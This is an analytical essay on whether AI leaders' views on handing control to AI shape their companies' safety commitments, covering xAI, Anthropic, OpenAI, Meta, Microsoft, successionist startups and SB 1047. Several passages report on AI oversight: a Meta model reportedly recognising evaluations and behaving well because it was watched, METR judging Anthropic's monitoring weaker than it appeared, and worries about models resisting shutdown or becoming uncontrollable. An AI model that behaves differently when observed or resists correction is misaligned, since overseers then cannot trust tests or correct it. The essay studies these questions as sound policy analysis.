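OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk was insincere, suggesting he was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as the people he was suing. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* counts this among the moments he seemed disingenuous, since xAI issues such documents itself. Axios thought he was trolling. He may also have been objecting to the term, since xAI calls them model cards.

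Musk's concern about AI is probably at least partly sincere. He was warning about AI by 2015, eight years before he had an AI company of his own to promote, and he later supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months. But he had registered xAI that same month, and a pause would have helped it catch up, so the letter is weak evidence of whether he was sincere.

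Musk's attitude also doesn't explain when xAI's commitments improved. He has opposed human replacement since at least 2015, yet xAI published no framework for its current models until August 2025. Its promises became stricter as California and the European Union introduced rules that applied equally to labs whose leaders had never worried about extinction.

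## Do public promises to keep humans in charge change what labs do?

Elon Musk's warnings did little to make xAI careful. In November 2026, leaders of several other companies also promised to defend human control. They were arguing about deliberately handing authority to AI. Someone can favor that and still be appalled by the idea of AI replacing humanity, so the dispute was more about power than about human survival.

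### The report about Anthropic

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, published on November 25, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep control. According to Mills, Dario Amodei and others think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control of work such as curing diseases and preventing disasters after AI has proved better at it.

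Mills's sources were unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, so readers can't tell how many employees hold the view or whether any of them make decisions about safety. Castro noted that Axios told Newsweek it stood by the report, but this only shows that Axios trusts its sources.

Mills also described a slide, several years old, that came out in a lawsuit and presented Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". One old slide is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe now.

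Amodei's own remarks are better evidence because anyone can check them. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentions a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people.

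Some of Amodei's remarks were forecasts. He offered the AI-run economy as one possibility among several, and someone can predict that AI will run laboratories without wanting it to. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The remarks suggest that he would hand over some important decisions, but they don't establish that he wants AI to govern.

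### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on X the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said he had written hundreds of pages of essays arguing that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a central authority might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination.

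He then distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing tasks. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He said more autonomy for AI in driving, drug design and programming is "clearly desirable in many cases" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*), but he thought society might need to slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt.

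The distinction is clear for a self-driving car but much less clear for public administration. Assessing one claim for disability benefits is a task, but an AI that assesses all of them largely determines how a state treats disabled people. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics anymore. If that happened, people would have lost control without anyone having decided to hand it over.

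AI research is harder still to classify. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he didn't say where the limit should be or address his older remarks, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Amodei gives writing software as an example of a task, but some of this software helps build the next Claude.

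In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) objects that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI at all. Lovely opposes building AGI, but he also points out that, by Amodei's own estimates, powerful AI could arrive before democratic control of it is in place. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to shape the model's values and behavior, but said he would not do this now because legislation is so slow. In September he told CBS that a group of democratic governments might share in governing the technology, and that arranging this would take years. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027.

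### What the other leaders said

Alexandr Wang said that nobody should be "okay" with a handover three days before the Axios report. Mills writes that Wang was reflecting on the approach of superintelligence after Anthropic made a breakthrough on a famous mathematics problem. Wang was therefore responding to a competitor's success and to a worldview that some people in the industry already associated with Amodei.

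Sam Altman went further than Wang in describing what people might lose. He said earlier that month that if curing cancer meant having to "lose all agency and control", AI companies were making "a terrible sales pitch". At The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei later used about AI government. In September, he had told the United Nations Security Council that powerful AI should remain under human control and international oversight. Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are therefore closer than the dispute suggests, as Amodei pointed out.

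Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, proposed in his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* building very capable AI that serves people, stays within limits and does not have a high degree of autonomy. In September 2026 he published a warning about Claude. He argued that Anthropic was training the model to expect that it might be conscious, and that an AI which believed its rights were under attack could become impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). But when Amodei complained in November that rivals were repeating slogans about human control, Suleyman sided with him.

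Dean Ball of OpenAI gave his Harvard lecture on the AI industry's "silent consensus" in October, and OpenAI published it on November 18. He attributed the consensus to a sense of inevitability rather than approval, although he told Mills that some people do think a handover would be good. According to The Harvard Crimson, he argued in the lecture that believers had misjudged the pace of change. He said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted much more unemployment than there is. But he conceded that "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go if AI-run companies began to outcompete human ones.

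Ball was speaking for himself, so his opposition does not commit OpenAI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the post that launched his team's blog, Ball (2026) cites James Madison's doubt that written limits, or "parchment barriers", could hold back power, and the same doubt applies to promises by AI companies.

### Commitments that outsiders could check

None of the November statements came with a budget, a limit on what AI may do alone, or a new rule for releases. The companies had made more specific commitments earlier.

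| Company | Safety budget | Limit on AI autonomy | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No current figure known; the 2023 computing pledge lapsed | No live internet access in frontier training, and a central way to halt it | A board committee has the final say over major releases |
| Anthropic | No figure known | Refusal of two military and security uses; no stated limit on self-improvement | A safety framework whose pause pledge Anthropic has revised |
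| Meta | No figure known | Tests for loss of control; no stated limit on handover | No release while a model's risk remains high |
| Microsoft | No figure known | Tests for advanced autonomy | A pause if the company can't reduce a risk enough |

A safety budget would be the easiest of these commitments to check, but companies rarely promise one. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei cited Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, as proof of its commitment to safety. He said the work had no commercial value at the time, so sales don't explain the spending. Outsiders would still need to know how much Anthropic spent to judge what it gave up.

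OpenAI's limits are mostly about containing its models, and the company tightened them after security failures and two pauses. The limits don't restrict how much of OpenAI's research AI may do. Altman wants people to have "agency over the future", but he also expects AI to do a significant part of that research soon.

In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing any model with "critical" risk and not to release any with "high" risk until it had reduced the danger. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI that escapes human control. Meta later added loss of control, and in April 2026 it applied the new rules to Muse Spark, its first major model from the lab Wang leads. Meta reported that the model was not autonomous enough to carry out the dangerous scenarios the company had tested.

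Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory, found that Meta's Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had examined. It sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of human control if the model recognizes the test, so Meta had reason to doubt some of its own safety tests. Meta disclosed the finding but decided that it was no reason to delay the launch. That was defensible for a model of limited ability, but it does not suggest that Meta's leaders are unusually cautious about control.

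Meta did become more restrictive about publishing its models. It had released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its earlier Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark's private. A company can correct or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, had written in July 2025 that safety concerns would make the company more careful about what it published. Keeping the weights private also stops competitors from using an expensive model for free.

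In the same letter, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work. Wang's post continued a theme Meta had used for more than a year. The theme may well reflect what Zuckerberg believes, but it also suits a company that sells to individuals.

Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, matches the company's public statements better. It lists advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research, among the capabilities that need special review, and commits Microsoft to pausing development and deployment if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk. Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that the company would stop developing any system that might run away from people. But Microsoft has never led the industry with a model of its own, so it has had to give up little to keep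 that promise so far.

The timing of Suleyman's essay also has a commercial explanation. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently until a new agreement lifted this restriction in October 2025. About nine days later, Suleyman announced his superintelligence team and its humanist purpose, when Microsoft needed a way to distinguish itself from labs that were well ahead.

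Microsoft also sells access to other companies' AI, including Claude, the model Suleyman warned about, and it has invested in Anthropic. If Microsoft drops Claude, outsiders won't know whether it did so for safety or to save money, because Suleyman said in June that the company wanted to "eliminate" what it pays Anthropic.

Anthropic has made the clearest sacrifice to limit AI's autonomy. It refused to let the US government use Claude for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration designated the company a threat to the national security supply chain and banned it from government contracts, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The magazine says OpenAI quickly agreed to do what Anthropic had refused, though OpenAI said its contract had similar limits.

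Anthropic, whose staff reportedly favor handover, therefore made a sacrifice to keep humans in control of weapons. But Amodei's remark to CBS suggests he does not regard the limit as permanent. The company also benefited when Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store within days, though Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it refused the government.

### Training Claude to accept oversight

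Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the Axios report by saying that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This would contradict the view that Mills's sources described if those employees wanted to hand over power now. But someone who expects a later handover has a strong reason to insist on oversight first, because people need time to find out which systems deserve trust. Someone who opposes any handover would want the same training, so it is poor evidence of which view Anthropic's leaders hold.

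The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 is consistent with a gradual handover of control to AI. In it, Anthropic puts support for human oversight ahead of Claude's other values during the current period of AI development, and says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI power that people could not take back, and wants to avoid such decisions for now. The constitution sets no test for when Claude would have earned more authority, and it gives no one outside the company a vote on that. Rules on both points would be easier to check than a general promise to keep humans in charge.

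Suleyman objects that the constitution may make Claude harder to control, since Anthropic wants it to "feel free to act as a conscientious objector". But the constitution allows Claude only to refuse openly to help Anthropic with something it considers wrong. It forbids sabotage, including lying, hiding or resisting being shut down. Suleyman's worry is still reasonable, because a model that learns to refuse on principle might also resort to sabotage under pressure.

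Whether the training works matters more than what Anthropic intends by it. On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm because of misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that their developers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

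METR was much more critical of Anthropic's evidence. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

If METR is right, Claude's training had not yet faced a hard test, because the models probably could not have caused a catastrophe even if the training had failed. That will become less reassuring as the models become more capable. But METR's review doesn't suggest that Anthropic neglects safety because its staff accept a handover to AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of its safety work, wrote in September, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" People who believe this have good reason to want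 better monitoring, and a race to build the next model is a more likely reason for any shortfall in it.

Anthropic also let METR see material that made the company look worse, and METR published its criticism three weeks before Anthropic released its next flagship models. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have avoided such a review.

### Reasons to dismiss the promises

Politics and competition could explain the November statements without any change in belief. Castro cites a survey in which 77% of Americans worried that AI data centers would raise electricity costs, and another that found broad support for more oversight. In the week of the Axios report, Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible presidential candidate, said God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". An executive who promises to keep humans in charge is agreeing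 with voters and gives up nothing unless the promise restricts a product.

The statements also helped each speaker's company. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, who could present its lead as a threat to human freedom. Amodei had his own reasons to reply, because Anthropic had gone public a week earlier and its share price fell below its first-day level on the day he posted. His complaint that rivals had not changed their products was largely fair, but his own post announced no change to Claude.

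Only about ten days passed between the Axios report and early December, too short a time for a new budget or release policy to appear. The older promises are better evidence, and the labs' record of keeping them is mixed. OpenAI let its computing pledge lapse, while Anthropic kept its limits on military use even though doing so hurt the company.

### How a promise can become a standard

Staff can sometimes force a company to make a promise and act on it. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It did so because researchers were hard to replace, not because its leaders had changed their minds about humanity's future. The pledge probably affected Google's conduct for several years, but the company could withdraw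 it without anyone's permission, and did so in February 2025, when it faced much more pressure from competitors.

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about a fact, but American judges usually treat vague claims as "puffery", promotional talk that no reasonable person would rely on. Wang's statement that society should not accept a handover would almost certainly count as puffery. More specific claims, such as that a committee approved a release or that a company ran a particular test, could be provably false. Anthropic now faces a greater risk of such lawsuits because it has public shareholders.

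Laws can make a voluntary promise enforceable. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, Amodei argued that AI's risks call for both voluntary steps by companies and "actions taken by governments that bind everyone". He also wants the government to be able to block the release of models it considers too dangerous. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* expresses doubt that such proposals will become law while Donald Trump is president and the industry gives so much money to politicians. If that doubt is justified, Amodei can support them with little consequence for Anthropic.

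California has already passed a narrower law, SB 53, with Anthropic's support (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If Meta or Microsoft wrote a limit on handing control to AI into its framework, the state could hold the company to it. But the law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain. A developer can also weaken its rules later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

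## How do startups led by researchers who accept human replacement treat safety?

The leaders who promised in November 2026 to keep humans in charge run large companies, where shareholders, customers and officials also influence what happens. If leaders' attitudes affect how their companies handle safety, the effect should be easier to see at a small company whose founder openly accepts human replacement and answers to few other people. Richard Sutton, Ben Goertzel, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Guillaume Verdon have all founded small AI companies and expressed some acceptance of human replacement. None of their companies sells a frontier model, which limits what we can learn from their conduct.

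### Richard Sutton and Oak Lab

Sutton joined Keen Technologies in 2023. John Carmack, a programmer famous for the games Doom and Quake, had founded it the year before to build AGI. Carmack doesn't necessarily share Sutton's view of succession. He has argued that AI won't suddenly leap far beyond people, but someone could accept that prediction whether or not they think AI should succeed humanity.

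In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen to start Oak Lab. Their reasons were technical. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Most AI models stop learning after training. Sutton and Javed want to build agents that keep learning, because they think the world is too big for any model to learn in advance. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Cole, 2026) reports that their long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, about enough for a few light bulbs.

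One method Sutton favors is streaming reinforcement learning. The agent predicts how well things will go, acts, then uses a new prediction to correct the old one. It learns from each observation once and then discards it. *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮* (黄, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes work by Sutton's student Kris De Asis, who says the method matched a standard one with about 1/140 of the computing power. The tasks were video games and robot simulations, so such systems are far from being a threat to anyone.

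At the same event, held at Tsinghua University in Beijing on December 3, Sutton advised researchers who want to understand intelligence not to be distracted by commercial applications, specialist knowledge, the search for optimal solutions, safety, privacy or interpretability. A founder who thinks this way is unlikely to hire a safety team soon. But his list also included commercial applications, so he may want to protect basic research from all practical concerns.

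At Tsinghua he said that people might build beings smarter than themselves within 15 years. That forecast makes the advice harder to defend than it was when he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades and could reasonably have considered safety research premature.

Sutton compares AI to children when he describes how people and AI could get along. "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled," he said in a remark quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. His nonprofit, the Openmind Research Institute, is working with a Chinese company on a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, where sturdy robots will learn by trial and error for months at a time. According to 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he hopes that a careful upbringing will prepare robots to join human society and serve it. But children inherit much of their concern for other people biologically, whereas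 Sutton wants to reward agents for making progress in learning. An agent with that reward might never come to care about anyone.

He also sees less need than most safety researchers for AI to share human goals. In a 2025 speech reported by the Shanghai government, he proposed "decentralized cooperation" as a more robust alternative to a common purpose. He told 金 that openness about advanced research makes misuse less likely, although Oak Lab, a for-profit company, will need to protect some inventions in the short term. Openness could help outsiders find mistakes, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that acts on its own.

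Oak Lab has no known safety policy, and in July it was still raising money. If its approach works, safety testing will become harder. Labs normally test a finished model before releasing it, but an agent that keeps learning can change after it passes, so Oak Lab would have to keep testing it in use. Whether Sutton plans for that will be better evidence of how his attitude affects the lab's handling of safety than the lack of a policy in the company's first months.

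### Goertzel, Schmidhuber and Verdon

Goertzel's view is closer to humans merging with technology than to being replaced by it. His 2010 book *A Cosmist Manifesto* includes a list of convictions, mostly by the futurist Giulio Prisco, that begins, "Humans will merge with technology, to a rapidly increasing extent." According to the list, some people will remain human while others grow into new forms of intelligence. In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET, which runs an online marketplace for AI services and funds research on AGI.

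Goertzel has done more public work on safety than the other three. He once directed research at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that AI could kill everyone. In 2010 he rejected its argument that building AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end humanity. He thought researchers would learn more about making AGI ethical by experimenting with early versions. In 2012 he and Joel Pitt published *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, and in 2024 he helped organize a conference in Panama on beneficial AGI. None of this commits SingularityNET to testing a system or delaying a release. He also wants many people to share control of AI. This would guard against a single bad owner but could make a dangerous system very hard to shut down.

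Schmidhuber accepts replacement more plainly. In a 2015 Reddit Q&A, he told people to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone, not the last one" on the universe's path to greater complexity, and to be content with that. In 2014 he co-founded NNAISENSE, a Swiss company that applies AI to manufacturing and other industries. Its advisers have included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to research on AI catastrophe, who probably wouldn't have advised the company if he had thought its work dangerous.

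Verdon helped start e/acc under the name Beff Jezos. In a 2022 statement of its principles, he and another pseudonymous writer said that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes them arguing that physics favors futures in which matter captures more energy, and that people should help speed this up. These statements express indifference to whether humans survive, rather than a wish for them to disappear.

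Verdon's company, Extropic, designs chips that use random electrical noise to do some of the calculations in AI models, in the hope of using far less energy. A chipmaker has little ability to test its customers' models for dangerous capabilities. But much cheaper computing would let more companies train powerful models, so if Extropic succeeds, it could affect safety across the industry even without building a model itself.

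Mechanize, founded in 2025, also supplies AI labs, building simulated workplaces where they can train models to do people's jobs. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, wrote that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to begin it, according to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Someone could be resigned to automation in this way and still want humans to control the future.

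### Why a missing safety policy proves little

If a company's systems can't cause a catastrophe, safety measures would reduce danger very little, so a leader who dreads human replacement has no more reason to write a safety framework than one who welcomes it. California's legislators reasoned similarly in SB 53, which requires a framework only from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

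Startups whose leaders hold no known successionist views often have no safety policy either. One example is Normal Computing, which works on the same general kind of chip as Extropic. Magic, a coding startup that had only about two dozen employees in 2024, is an exception. That year it published an "AGI Readiness Policy", promising to run a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on a coding benchmark. But Magic hoped to automate AI research as well as ordinary programming, so it was planning a more dangerous product than a factory controller or a chip. This danger explains its policy at least as well as its founders' attitudes do.

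| Company | Leader's attitude | Product | Reported funding | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Lab | Approval (Sutton) | Agents that keep learning | Not final in July 2026 | None known |
| SingularityNET | Merge (Goertzel) | Platform and AGI research | $36 million token sale, 2017 | Papers and a conference, but no known framework |
| NNAISENSE | Acceptance (Schmidhuber) | Industrial AI | Undisclosed round, 2017 | None known |
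| Extropic | Indifference (Verdon) | Chips | $14.1 million, 2023 | None known |
| Normal Computing | None known | Chips | $8.5 million, 2023 | None known |
| Magic | None known | Coding models | About $465 million by 2024 | Published in 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safety first (Sutskever) | None released | About $7 billion by 2026 | None known |

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They planned to make safe superintelligence their first product, so that short-term commercial pressure wouldn't affect their work. But in their founding statement, they said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

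SSI has told the public almost nothing since then. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) reports that after two years SSI had published no research, and that its website had long offered little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. SSI has no revenue, so SB 53 wouldn't require it to publish a framework. The secrecy may be a precaution, since rivals can't copy methods they haven't seen. But outsiders can't tell how much of SSI's computing power goes to safety, or whether it has ever held back a dangerous result. They also couldn't distinguish Sutskever's company from Sutton's by published safety policies alone.

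The plan to release nothing early has also weakened. In November 2025, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something sooner if superintelligence took a long time, and that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI. In July 2026, NVIDIA still described SSI as having "one goal and one product" when it announced a partnership with the company. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that NVIDIA had taken a substantial stake in SSI, which expected to have ten times as much computing power within a year.

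Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some SSI investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, and that one had said a first model would come out within days. SSI does not appear to have released one by early December. If the report is right, SSI faces some of the commercial pressure its founders hoped to avoid, even without customers.

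Globes also reported speculation that SSI's model can change its own weights while it reads a document. If so, the model would pose the same testing problem as Oak Lab's agents. Unnamed experts thought SSI had found a way to do this without the model losing its safety training, but SSI has released no evidence.

SSI is a small company with a lot of money. Its LinkedIn page listed 33 people in July, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), while Globes reported more than 50 employees a month later. SiliconANGLE (2026) put its valuation at $32 billion. Unlike Oak Lab, SSI has the resources to publish safety research, so it is choosing not to.

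Sutskever puts safety first but seems unsure how much of the future should belong to humans, so he isn't a perfect opposite to Sutton either. In the same interview with Patel, he suggested that it might be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, because the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so this might not keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

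### Why don't open successionists run the largest labs?

Open successionism may just be rare. If 5% of the people capable of running a frontier lab openly held this view, and chance alone decided who led Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, there would be a 74% chance that none of the six had an openly successionist leader. If 20% held it, the chance would be 26%. The 5% and 20% are invented, but the calculation shows that the absence of such leaders is weak evidence that anyone is keeping them out.

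Investors don't appear to avoid successionists, at least at small companies. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* opens with a partner at the firm saying she is "honored" to have Sutton as a guest. According to Amii, the Alberta research institute where Sutton is an adviser, the firm invested in Keen in 2022, before he joined. Sequoia has also been a partner of SSI since 2024. Gross, who co-founded SSI and left in 2025, invested in both Keen and Mechanize. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Alphabet, whose largest individual shareholder is Larry Page, also has a stake in SSI. These investors seem to choose talented researchers regardless of what those researchers think about humanity's future.

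Investors might be less tolerant of such views at a large lab. Few voters have heard of Oak Lab, but a chief executive of OpenAI or Google who welcomed human replacement would alarm customers and invite regulation. Shareholders could object for that reason even if they privately agreed. They would have little power over a founder who controlled the shareholder votes, as Page and Sergey Brin together did while Page ran Google.

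Staff can decide who leads a lab, as OpenAI's employees did when they forced Sam Altman's return in 2023. But they were choosing between Altman and the board, and nobody involved was known as a successionist. There is no confirmed case of a frontier lab's staff rejecting a leader for accepting human replacement. Staff could also favor such leaders, since people who find human replacement intolerable may be less likely to join a company trying to build superhuman AI.

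Some leaders may accept human replacement but not say so. Page has never published his view, and Dean Ball says that many people in the industry privately regard a handover as inevitable. If silence is the main explanation, we would expect leaders to speak more freely after they leave a large lab or give up control of one. We can't use Sutton to test this, because he has never led a large lab and has always been open about his views.

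The four researchers also made technical bets that attracted less money. Large language models made today's biggest labs rich, but Sutton told the Sequoia Capital podcast that they represent only about a quarter of intelligence. Goertzel combines neural networks with older, logic-based methods, and Verdon is building a new kind of chip. Their companies might have stayed small even if all four had been committed to keeping humans in charge. Sutton also may not want to run a giant company. According to 黄, he said at Tsinghua that even running a trillion-dollar company was a small thing compared with understanding intelligence.

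## Was opposition to AI safety bills driven by ideology or by money?

Even without running a frontier lab, people who accept human replacement could make AI less safe by helping to defeat laws that would make the labs more careful. Some of the loudest opponents of such laws in the United States were investors who admired accelerationism, the movement that Guillaume Verdon helped start. These investors also had a lot of money in AI companies, which could explain their opposition just as easily.

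### What accelerationists wrote

Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, starts his case for accelerationism with physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He cites dissipative adaptation, a theory that matter rearranges itself in ways that help it extract energy from its surroundings. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes his conclusion that people should follow this "will of the universe." Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a natural tendency doesn't give people a reason to further it, just as iron's tendency to rust doesn't give anyone a reason to help it rust.

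A few of the movement's claims are close to successionism. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes the view that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" is counterproductive. It also quotes a claim that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence (clever but not conscious AI), because evolution would put it at a disadvantage. If this were true, a successionist would have little need for safety research, since any AI that replaced humans would be a worthy successor. But nobody has shown that consciousness would give an AI an evolutionary advantage.

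Much of the movement was ordinary enthusiasm for making things. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes an anonymous supporter who urged people to "just build", whether a family or a spaceship. It reports that the movement caught the attention of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of Y Combinator. Some admirers added "e/acc" to their names online, but that doesn't establish that they agreed with the passages about the human form.

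Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints" but doesn't call for machines to replace people. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* reports that he hopes the human population will grow to 50 billion, about six times its current size. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage on what "joined human and machine intelligence" could do for medicine, and the passage describes a tool for doctors. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the interviewer Pethokoukis reads the manifesto as a case for economic growth, which seems right.

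In the passage most relevant to safety laws, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", 404 Media reported. He did not weigh these against the deaths AI might cause. He had explained why in an essay that June, which said AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. So he opposes safety rules because he thinks the danger is imaginary, not because he would welcome AI taking control.

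### What each explanation predicts

Ideology here means a conviction that AI should advance quickly or that governments should leave companies alone, whether or not it includes support for AI replacing humans. If ideology drove the opposition to safety bills, we would expect to find opposition even among people with no money at stake, and even to bills that would cost their opponents nothing. If money drove it, companies that a bill would burden should oppose it whatever their leaders believe, and should oppose it less when the burden is reduced.

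Neither test is conclusive. A company may oppose a harmless bill because it expects a stricter one to follow, and if the stricter bill counts as a cost, financial interest can explain opposition to almost any bill. People may also oppose a bill because they think it is badly written, then drop some of their objections once legislators fix it.

Supporters of safety laws can have mixed motives too. In his June essay, Andreessen borrowed a distinction between "Baptists", who want a rule because they believe in it, and "bootleggers", who want it because they will profit. For example, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization co-sponsored a California safety bill, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems. The company might have gained business from the bill's audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024, after critics pointed this out.

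### SB 1047

That bill was SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer would then have had to test whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, required yearly outside audits and let the state's attorney general sue.

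OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set the rules. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replied that leaving California would not exempt companies, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing their models for others to use.

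Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned hard against SB 1047, and Y Combinator organized a letter from more than 100 startups. Some opponents warned that founders could go to prison. The warning exaggerated an early provision that required developers to make certain statements under penalty of perjury. A founder would have had to lie to the state to risk prison. Legislators removed the provision that August.

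Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to sue AI companies mainly after a catastrophe or when one was imminent, rather than enforce detailed rules beforehand. Wiener accepted many of its changes, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain. Musk endorsed the bill a few days later, calling it a tough decision. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs signed a letter supporting the bill.

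Financial interest explains the three companies' opposition fairly well. All three expected to train models large enough for the bill to cover, and they opposed it even though their leaders had very different attitudes toward human replacement. Sam Altman favored merging humans with AI, while Demis Hassabis was not known for welcoming digital successors. Both had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, yet their companies opposed a bill meant to reduce such risks.

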